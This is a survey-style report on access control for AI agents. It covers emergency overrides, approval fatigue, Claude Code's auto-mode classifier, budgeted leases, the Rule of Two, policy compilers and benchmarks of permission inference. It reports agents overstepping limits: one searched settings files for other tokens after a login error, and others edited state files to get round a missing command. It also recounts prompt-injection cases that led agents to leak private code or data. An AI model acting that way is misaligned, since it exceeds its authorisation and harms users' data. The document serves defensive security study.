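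In their example, only the owner of a medical record can normally update or delete it. An emergency policy lets every user read any record, so that someone can check what medication a patient takes. It doesn't let them delete the record, as a spare administrator account probably would. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) narrows the override further by releasing only the records relevant to the emergency the system has inferred. A suspected allergic reaction might then give access to the patient's list of allergies but not their psychiatric notes.

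Companies keep emergency accounts for their cloud services too, often with permanent administrator rights, because the system that approves temporary access may itself have failed. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) objects that such accounts attract attackers, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an intruder used an account with elevated access. It recommends emergency accounts that hold no permissions and can only request brief access, with several approvers and an immediate alert to the security team. This protects better against attackers, but it works only if the approvers and the approval system are available during an outage.

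### When the exception becomes normal

Break-glass replaces prior approval with an alarm and a review, so it depends on overrides being rare enough for someone to review them. In hospitals, overrides have often been too common for that. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital records system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

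Spending just five minutes reviewing each of those 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours. Most of the overrides were probably legitimate, since hospital staff care for patients whom nobody had assigned to them in the system, but that makes any improper ones harder to find. Frequent overrides are also evidence that the regular policy is too narrow, so Brucker and Petritsch advise organisations to write regular policies that minimise the need for overrides.

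The same arrangement would suit an agent poorly. A nurse who opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity knows they risk losing their job. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent "has no fear of audit". It also works much faster than the people who would respond to the alarm. Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design published by the network company Cloudflare, that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a table before controls tuned to human speed have reacted. A short lease therefore protects less against an agent than against a person, since an agent making one call a second can make 3,600 calls with an hour-long token.

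Review could still deter the agent's owner. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an executive at the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for what it does. But a review needs a complete record. In a survey Zorz reports, 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they could see how their AI systems access data, while only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

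One solution is to reserve emergency access for people. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a component that checks agents' changes to computing infrastructure and refuses any it can't verify. If the checking machinery breaks down, a certified operator can sign an override, which raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. Agents never hold the emergency credentials, so an agent working alone at night has to stop and wait for an operator, even in a real emergency.

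A narrower exception could be reasonable for actions that people can undo. It is tolerable for an agent to restart a stuck server and for someone to review the decision in the morning, because a mistaken restart wastes only a few minutes. Later review is not enough when an agent sends customer data to an outside recipient, because nobody can recall the data.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

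If an agent can't be trusted with overrides, someone has to approve its requests beforehand. Most coding agents began this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

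A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless, but researchers and vendors suspect approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. Silverlock compares it to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention to its warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors not to take repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver.

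To test whether people catch dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose. But that doesn't explain the lower refusal rate later in sessions as easily as fatigue does.

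Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let it run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

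In 31 of the reports, the prompt itself gave the user too little information. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. Reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) puts it.

People also approve unnecessary actions that they understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of this overreach. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 let it permanently delete an old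 timesheet. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause fatigue. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, in which case their approval was a real decision that widened the task.

Another group in the study could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. They postponed the decision in 81% of their rules by choosing "ask", and later approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Yan cautions that the 67% isn't directly comparable with the 40%, because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

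These results suggest that agents should ask less often, about larger matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, supports asking less often. In its simulation, the reviewer tires with each request, and sending every action for review is less safe than sending a selection. Anthropic's data offers some support for asking about larger matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read them.

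*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing and protecting reviewers' attention. An organisation can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. A developer supervising their own coding agent does benefit, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to finish the job.

### Claude Code auto mode

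Anthropic responded by letting a model handle most approvals. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that a developer can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. A second model, called a classifier, examines riskier calls, such as shell commands and web requests, and decides whether to block them.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It also doesn't read the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A quick first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. Blocked calls go back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks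 in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). Claude lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

In the March tests, the second stage reduced the share of harmless calls that auto mode blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, across 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees. It also let more dangerous calls through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted a dangerous action that its user hadn't authorised. That is about nine cases, so a slightly different sample could have given a noticeably different rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the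 user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the PR's history.

An independent test in April produced a much worse figure. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because Claude made them by editing project files. For instance, when it lacked the usual command for removing something, it edited the file that recorded the system's state. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 32% of those that didn't. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an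 estimate for ordinary work, but the result does show how much auto mode relies on instructions that make clear what the user has authorised.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after these changes, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they stopped.

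Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Overall, the evidence favours the classifier over a person clicking through prompts, but Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

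Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode is only a partial example of just-in-time access. It decides on each action when the agent proposes it, but it doesn't issue a new credential for the action, and the agent can still reach credentials on the user's computer. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. Auto mode is designed to block such a search. If a separate service had issued credentials only as the agent needed them, there might have been no other tokens to find.

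### Elastic least privilege: making access expensive

Parkinson and colleagues, whose October 2026 proposal also supplied the GitHub example, would issue credentials in this way and deduct their use from a budget. An agent holds a small baseline of authority that doesn't draw on the budget. It can acquire more within limits set by its owner, but each addition is a lease that expires and draws on the budget by the minute. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent loses everything above the baseline.

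A ceiling forbids certain combinations outright. In the example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can send data out or change something. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of this combination that the session already has. The price of everything the agent holds above its baseline is multiplied by

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

so prices rise as the session approaches the forbidden combination. Each permission also has a weight for its power, with 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Ignoring repeated requests for the moment, the cost per minute is $s$ times the sum of these weights.

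Now the assistant has to fix the build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which anyone can write, so the session begins with untrusted input.

| What the agent asks to hold | Properties in the session | $\phi$ | $s$ | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public code | Untrusted input | 1/3 | 1.5 | $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ |
| Read and write the public code | Untrusted input, outside channel | 2/3 | 3 | $3 \times (1+3) = 12$ |
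| The same, and read private code | All three | 1 | None | Refused |

Gaining write access makes the earlier read access more expensive too, because it brings the session closer to the ceiling. The agent therefore saves money by reading first and requesting write access only when it knows what to change.

Repeated requests add a surcharge that fades over time. If the agent asks for write access six minutes after it asked to read, the surcharge multiplies the price of writing by about 1.22, and the total becomes $3 \times (1 + 1.22 \times 3) \approx 14$ units a minute. Six minutes of reading followed by six minutes of reading and writing cost 93 units. If the agent had requested both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have paid 240 units. Its budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

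The researchers also simulate an attack in which a malicious issue contains a request for the user's private code. The hijacked agent requests one private repository a minute, and the surcharge raises its budget use from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, it doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The owner receives a single request covering 22 repositories, which looks strange during an issue summary, and the budget then runs out. By then the agent has already read private code, and only the ceiling stops it from publishing that code. The ceiling still applies after the leases expire, because a session keeps the properties of everything the agent has held in it.

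Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. Its figures come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible. They can guarantee a limit on how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, if every route to a resource goes through the system that issues credentials. They add that this limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds.

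The surcharges and multipliers would achieve more if agents planned around them, but agents may not do so. In the experiment described earlier, showing agents the privilege of their tools changed their behaviour, but often they changed only the order in which they tried the tools. Tu and Tu found that telling their untrained model to use less privilege lowered its rate of over-privileged choices by only four percentage points. A planner might also overreact and abandon legitimate work to save its budget.

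An attacker could spend the agent's budget to stop it working, or use the prices to find out which resources are sensitive. The ceiling also blocks some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading public issues, unless the owner makes an exception. If an agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. The owner must then judge, as in policy mining, whether frequent use justifies standing access.

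### Cloudflare's model: leases without requests for more

Silverlock keeps the short-lived credential but doesn't let the agent gain authority during a task. His Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, or a blueprint for products, and he reports no deployment of the whole design. People write a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system combines the template with the permissions of whoever started it to set the most access the agent can have. The credential expires with the task and works only with a key that the model never receives, so a stolen copy is useless on its own.

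From then on the agent's permissions can only shrink. A component called the Trust Ratchet removes some of them when the agent is about to receive protected data. The agent receives the data only after every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the tighter rules.

Silverlock's example is a nightly job that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The job begins with permission to contact the payment company's support desk, but the ratchet removes it before the agent sees the report, leaving access only to the two ledgers and a fixed form for posting the summary. One ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the support tool no longer works, and a direct network connection to the support desk also fails.

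A risky action within the original limit may still require a person's approval, but that person can't restore permissions the ratchet has removed. If the job needs more, someone has to authorise a new task in a fresh environment, and any protected data carried into that task keeps its restrictions. This spares people most of the prompts they would otherwise click through, but a nightly job with an incomplete template will keep failing until somebody changes the template.

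## Limits set in advance by people

In Silverlock's design, people write the task templates before any agent starts work, and the agent cannot loosen them. The strongest argument for such limits is that a fixed policy does not depend on how the task is worded, so persuasive wording cannot change what it allows. An attacker may fool an agent or a policy generator, and a tired user may approve a bad request, but a rule that no agent may delete a repository applies every time. OpenAI recommends such controls in its guidance for companies and says they should still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

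A fixed policy is also easier to audit, because a security team can read it before deployment, test it, and correct it for every user at once. A policy generator may write a different policy each time it runs. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write policies for the same function several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The policies had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 means identical. They were much closer in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

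These advantages depend on people deciding beforehand. The participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for most of their rules, which only postponed the decision.

### Permissions boundaries in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, lets an administrator attach a permissions boundary to a user or role. As AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains, the boundary sets the most that the user's own policies can grant. If those policies allow the operations in $P$ and the boundary allows those in $B$, the user can perform

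$$P \cap B$$

A permissions boundary grants nothing by itself. In one of AWS's examples, a user named Shirley has a boundary that covers storage, monitoring and virtual machines, but her policy only lets her create new users. The boundary and the policy have no permissions in common, so she can't do anything.

Another example is closer to the situation with agents. María, an administrator, wants Zhang to create user accounts. He may give new users any permissions they need, but only if he attaches a boundary that María wrote, which he can't edit or remove. When he forgets to attach it, AWS rejects the request. He then attaches it to an account for Nikhil and gives that account full rights to manage other users. María's boundary leaves those rights out, so Nikhil can change his own password but can't create accounts for other people.

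A policy generator could do Zhang's job. María would not have to trust its judgement about each task, because its mistakes could not let an agent act outside the boundary.

However, AWS also lets people attach a policy to a resource, and some of these policies bypass the boundary. If the policy on a stored password allows Nikhil to read it, he can, even though his boundary doesn't include stored passwords. Only an explicit ban would stop him. Anyone using a boundary to limit what agents can do should therefore explicitly forbid the most dangerous operations, instead of just leaving them out.

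### The Rule of Two

A boundary like María's is applied to each operation separately, but the leak in the Invariant Labs demonstration came from a combination of reading public issues, reading private code and opening a pull request. A coding assistant might legitimately do each of these.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the combination. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

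- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three in the same session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check. Parkinson and colleagues use this rule as the ceiling in their elastic design. The organisation's security team sets the ceiling separately from the limits that the agent's owner chooses.

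Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check messages to unfamiliar recipients. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. The rule leaves the choice to the developer, who at least knows what the assistant is for.

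Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Any injection it picked up while browsing would still be in its context, so it also must not be able to change those systems.

The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how easily an agent can be fooled. But Meta warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trusted input may still delete a database by accident.

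Agents can also break the rule together even when each one obeys it. Suppose one agent reads public issues and writes notes to an internal file, and a second reads that file and private code, then publishes a report. If the company treats its internal files as trusted, each agent has only two of the properties. An instruction hidden in an issue could reach the second agent through the notes and make it publish the code. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses such cases. He proposes mapping which agents can influence each other, through shared resources or messages, and reviewing their permissions together.

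### CSAgent: policies drafted during development

Gong and colleagues wanted fixed policies that could still take account of the user's purpose. Their system, CSAgent, covers agents that operate a computer through software interfaces, typed commands or the screen. During development, a language model goes through the documentation or code of each application:

1. It classifies each function as harmless, dangerous, or safe only under certain conditions.
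2. For each conditional function, it predicts the purposes for which a user might want it.
3. It writes rules for each purpose, which developers can then review and correct.

The rules for deleting a file depend on the purpose. If the purpose is to remove a particular file, the user must have mentioned it and the system must not depend on it. If it is to clean up temporary files, they must be in a temporary directory and old enough. If it is to organise files by removing duplicates and outdated versions, a recent backup must exist.

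When the agent runs, a model matches the user's request to the listed purposes and extracts details such as file names. Ordinary code then checks the rules before each action. If a check fails, CSAgent can ask the user or tell the agent to try something else.

The wording of the task therefore still has some effect on CSAgent. In the earlier case, where coding agents tidied a directory and deleted an old backup containing credentials, the result would depend on which purpose the model chose. The rules for temporary files would protect the backup, but the rules for outdated versions might not. Still, the model can only choose among policies that somebody had a chance to review.

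The researchers compared CSAgent with a system that wrote a policy before each action:

| Attacks that succeeded | Policy written at run time | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (software interfaces) | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench (typed commands) | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 5.09% | 1.21% |

Without protection, 47.18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The paper's main result is that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks, but this figure is based on a geometric mean, which gives extra weight to the very low attack success rate on AgentBench. An ordinary average across the three benchmarks is 98.9%. The AgentBench and AndroidWorld attacks were also simpler than real ones, because the researchers created them by pairing user requests with actions that didn't match.

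CSAgent reduced the agents' success at their tasks by an average of 9.33%. The drop was larger on AgentDojo under attack, where agents completed 35.48% of their tasks with CSAgent and 53.75% without protection. Many of these tasks depend on emails or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. A failed check ended the task in the tests, though in normal use CSAgent could ask the user what to do. CSAgent also made AgentDojo tasks take 48% longer, compared with 104% longer when policies were written at run time.

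Part of CSAgent's advantage comes from using a stronger model to write the policies, which is practical because it happens only once. The security tests used the policies that this model generated, so they show little about what human review adds. CSAgent had an average of 150 policies for each AndroidWorld application, and few developers seem likely to review them all carefully.

### PCAS: rules about what has already happened

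*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, later renamed FORGE, a system that enforces rules that depend on the history of a task. PCAS adds its checks to an existing agent program. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before the agent acts, PCAS follows the arrows backwards and checks what it finds against rules written in a language based on Datalog, which derives new facts from known ones. In the original design, an action goes ahead only if some rule allows it and no rule forbids it.

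One of their policies is close to the Rule of Two. It blocks an email to an outside recipient if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. The researchers tested this by having an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise a file about another company. The file contained a fake notice with orders to send secret merger plans to an "auditor". The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a written instruction not to leak data, and in none with PCAS. It could still email a quarterly report to a colleague under PCAS.

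Rules about an agent's past actions can also enforce the order of its work. In a demonstration with GitHub's Copilot, a rule stopped the agent from uploading code that hadn't passed a security scan since its latest edit. The agent had written a search function that let attackers alter database queries. The rule blocked the upload, the scan found the flaw, and the agent fixed it. The enforcer doesn't need to analyze the code to apply such a rule, but any flaw the scanner misses will get through.

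Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They first chose six tasks that tempted agents to break company rules, such as a customer who keeps pressing for a cancellation that the airline doesn't allow. Across three models, the share of runs that succeeded rose from 48% to 93%. The later version of the paper covers all 164 tasks, and its figures imply smaller gains, with overall success rising from about 75% to 81% for the airline and from 86% to 87% for the shop. These gains came from tasks in which the enforcer had blocked something.

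PCAS guarantees that no action breaking a rule will run, as long as every action passes through the enforcer and the graph is complete, but it can't guarantee that the rules are right. The researchers wrote their first rules with a coding agent's help and checked them by hand. As printed, one of these rules refused every cancellation where the customer's reason was an accidental booking. The later version accounts for the airline's policy of allowing any cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The first version would have refused a customer who had booked the wrong flight by accident an hour earlier.

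Software can catch some of these errors before deployment. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into rules and checks them for structural faults. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One of these rules came from an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. It blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could have succeeded. But the check doesn't compare the rules with the original policy, so it would miss a consistent rule that misstates the policy, such as the one on cancellations.

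### Theft or refunds

Tiffany and colleagues, who developed Sapien, object that if a fixed rule allows payments, a hijacked agent can steal money while summarising an inbox, but if the rule forbids them, the agent can't refund Ben's $40. The only purpose anyone can fix in advance for a general-purpose agent is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to produce a useful rule.

A rule fixed in advance can still refer to earlier transactions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shop whose refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. This rule prevents dishonest customers from diverting the money but still allows legitimate refunds.

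A similar rule for a personal agent might be that it never sends people more than they have sent the user. Ben would get his $40, while Eve, who sent one cent, could get only one cent back. But the agent also couldn't pay the user's rent. Somebody would have to add exceptions for the landlord, the plumber, and so on. The shop's rule works because its refunds all follow one pattern, but a personal agent makes many kinds of payments.

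*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) finds a fixed payment rule from CaMeL both too strict and too lenient for general use. The rule requires the recipient to come from the user, so it would block a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week", which doesn't name the recipient. The rule also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so an injection could increase a payment to a permitted recipient.

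*MetaPermit* (2026) keeps its rules fixed but uses a model to judge whether a call's details match the user's goal. It can therefore allow a refund but block a transfer to an attacker, even when both use the same tool. This answers the objection, but only by making the decision depend again on a model's interpretation of the request.

### A derived grant under a fixed ceiling

Many recent designs use both kinds of policy. Software derives a grant for the task, and the grant counts only where it lies within a ceiling that people have set. If $F$ is the derived grant, $A(F)$ its footprint and $C$ the set of operations under the ceiling, the agent can perform

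$$E = A(F) \cap C$$

For a task that needs the operations in $T$, the surplus and the shortfall are then

$$E \setminus T = (A(F) \setminus T) \cap C \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \setminus E = (T \setminus A(F)) \cup (T \setminus C)$$

An unnecessary operation is permitted only if both the generator and the people who set the ceiling allow it, but a necessary one is blocked if either leaves it out. This is a reason to keep the ceiling fairly wide and to exclude mainly operations that none of the agent's tasks should need.

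AWS already supports this arrangement. A program can supply a session policy when it starts a temporary session, and the session then gets only the permissions that the session policy, the role's own policy and the role's permissions boundary all allow. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as part of the user's authority, bounded by organisational policy. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* combines the task with the agent's role and company policy. In *AgentBetta* (2026), the software may predict that another permission would help, but it can request only permissions from a set defined outside the agent. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), the system fixes a grant's maximum permissions when it issues the grant, so a looser policy introduced later can't expand them.

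*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lets an agent gain more permissions below the ceiling by providing evidence, such as a record of passed tests. The paper treats this as a way to make the agent more reliable, not as a security control, because an agent may be able to fabricate the evidence. The ceiling therefore has to hold even if the evidence is fake.

For the GitHub assistant, suppose the company sets two limits. No agent may delete a repository, and no session may combine public issues, private code and the ability to write. The policy generator might then derive any of these grants:

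| Derived grant | What the ceiling does |
|---|---|
| Read issues in the game repository | Allows all of it |
| Read that repository's build log and edit its code | Allows all of it |
| The same, and delete the repository | Removes the deletion |
| Read public issues and private code, and open pull requests | Refuses the combination |
| Read issues in the game repository and edit every public repository | Allows all of it |

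The first grant would stop the Invariant Labs attack even without the ceiling. The ceiling matters if the derivation goes wrong and the generator produces the fourth grant. Each operation in that grant is acceptable on its own, so a fixed set $C$ can't express the limit. The enforcer has to track what the session has already held, as in elastic least privilege.

The last grant is far too broad for summarising issues, but it passes because it breaks neither limit. The second grant is correct for repairing the build, but the log could contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a back door to the game. Both the grant and the ceiling permit that edit, since the repair requires editing the same code.

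The ceiling can also block legitimate work. If the build fails because of a package in a private repository, an assistant that has read public issues can't both inspect the package and write the fix. Someone would have to approve an exception or start a new session that reads only trusted text.

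## How accurately models infer the permissions a task needs

A ceiling stops only a policy generator's worst mistakes, so avoiding the rest depends largely on whether a model can work out what a task needs. Published rates of exactly correct answers range from 15% to 99%, mostly because the tests differed greatly in what they required. Most of these rates are also based on one right answer per task, though many tasks don't have a single right answer.

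### Tasks with no single smallest grant

Xu tested the assumption on tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers, which list the permissions that allow each operation. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface programs use to reach services such as Outlook and Teams. Google's covers 23,852 methods. Almost half of these methods accept more than one permission, or scope, and one accepts any of 73.

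Xu built tasks from the tables by grouping operations on the same kind of resource, then had a program list the smallest sufficient grants for each task. Here one grant is smaller than another if its footprint lies strictly inside the other's:

$$F \sqsubset G \iff A(F) \subsetneq A(G)$$

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. But the footprints of two sufficient grants can overlap without either containing the other. Both grants may then be minimal, and the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to choose.

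This happened in 3.2% of 2,822 Google tasks and in 29.8–33.3% of Graph tasks, depending on how the program signs in. (The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks.) One example is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two scopes are minimal for this task:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
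| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Xu counted changes mainly by the type of web request a method uses, which is why a scope with "read-only" in its name has 61 of them. Even so, a hijacked agent could do more damage to data with the first scope and look into many more services with the second. A company with good backups and a lot of confidential material outside BigQuery might prefer the first, while a company whose business would stop if a table were corrupted might prefer the second.

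Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. For editing a message in Teams, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft rates its permissions on a four-level scale of privilege, but it gives both permissions in a competing pair the same rating in 67% of pairs in one of the two main sign-in modes and 74% in the other. In one pair with the same rating, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can call the service) and the other reaches 11.

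Other measures don't reliably show which grant is broader either. Xu compared the grants on four: operations allowed, operations that change something, services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

The vendors could remove these ties by adding a permission that covers only the overlap between the two footprints, since the overlap also contains the task and is smaller than either footprint. The ambiguity therefore comes from the permissions the vendors offer, and Google's finer-grained list has much less of it. Xu's rates are for tasks built from the tables, so an agent doing real work could face these choices more or less often.

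I think the damage to the idea of least privilege is limited, one might say, to the ties themselves.

A generator is still clearly wrong if it leaves out an operation the task needs or chooses a grant that strictly contains another sufficient one. The ties matter mainly for tests that accept only one right answer.

### How six models chose between sufficient grants

Xu then gave 285 Graph tasks to six leading models from six vendors. For each task, a model saw a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some strictly larger, and had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

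The models picked the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. A grant of 50 operations can count as minimal even when another has only 10, as long as at least one of those 10 is missing from the 50. Most benchmarks would give full marks for choosing the larger grant in that case.

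In another test, every grant on the list was minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names. They chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time and the widest 20.6%. When Xu added the number of operations each grant allowed, the models chose the narrowest 79.9% of the time. A policy generator could easily use these counts too, since software can compute them from the vendor's table.

All of these lists contained only grants sufficient for the task, so the models couldn't grant too little access or invent a scope that doesn't exist, both of which a working policy generator can do.

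### Choosing permissions from a menu

The best results come from *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system for agents that use a web browser. The paper proposes that website owners write a menu of named policies, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order up to a set price. A model reads the user's request and picks the smallest set of policies that covers it. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then checks the requests the browser sends to the website. It checks these requests rather than clicks because the same click can open an email or delete it, depending on the page.

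The researchers tested three models from 2025 on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 picked exactly the right policies in 207 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 204 and GPT-5.1 in 201. In the few errors, models either left out permissions the task needed or granted ones it didn't. One model left out the permission to rename a list when asked to create a list of clothes and then rename it. Another confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Models were less reliable when they also had to fill in values such as a maximum price, getting 81–97% of 32 shopping tasks fully correct.

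These tasks were unusually clear. Meng and colleagues rewrote them to name the website and include realistic limits, and their system grants nothing when a request doesn't say which site to use. They also designed the menus so that the policies formed a partial order, which they say makes the least-privileged option unambiguous. A partial order doesn't guarantee this, because it can leave two options unranked, as with the BigQuery scopes. The menu needs to offer a single smallest set of permissions for each task.

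*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models choose skills and tools for tasks involving email, online shopping and files. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of work, with stated limits. In the first part, a model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. In the second, it receives a skill and picks the tools for the job from about 60. Narrow and broad options can often do the same job, but the broad ones are tempting because they tend to need fewer details, such as the name of a folder.

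Ten models picked a skill with too much privilege, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5–52.7% of 600 requests. For tools the range was 45.2–66.6% of 1,543 requests. The wording of the request made an enormous difference:

| Failure rate across the ten models | Clear request | Harder request |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a skill | 3.3–16.7% | 75.3–87.3% when the wording suggested a broader job |
| Picking tools | 4.5–50.9% | 75.0–97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer details |

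With clear requests, FORTIS's results for skills are not so far from ceLLMate's. The instructions also differed. ceLLMate's models were told to select the minimal set, while FORTIS's were not told about least privilege or shown the privilege levels. FORTIS therefore measures what models do without being asked to limit privileges, and a policy generator that is asked to do so might do better. Li and colleagues plausibly argue that ambiguity is normal in real requests, but they deliberately wrote it into their test requests, so the benchmark can't show how common it is.

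Li and colleagues also conclude that models err only by granting too much privilege, but their failure rate leaves out answers that granted too little. Every answer was exactly right, over-privileged, under-privileged or unusable, so subtraction gives the under-privileged share, which is 17–29% of tool selections, depending on the model. This is probably an underestimate, because an answer that added a wrong tool and omitted a necessary one counted only as over-privileged.

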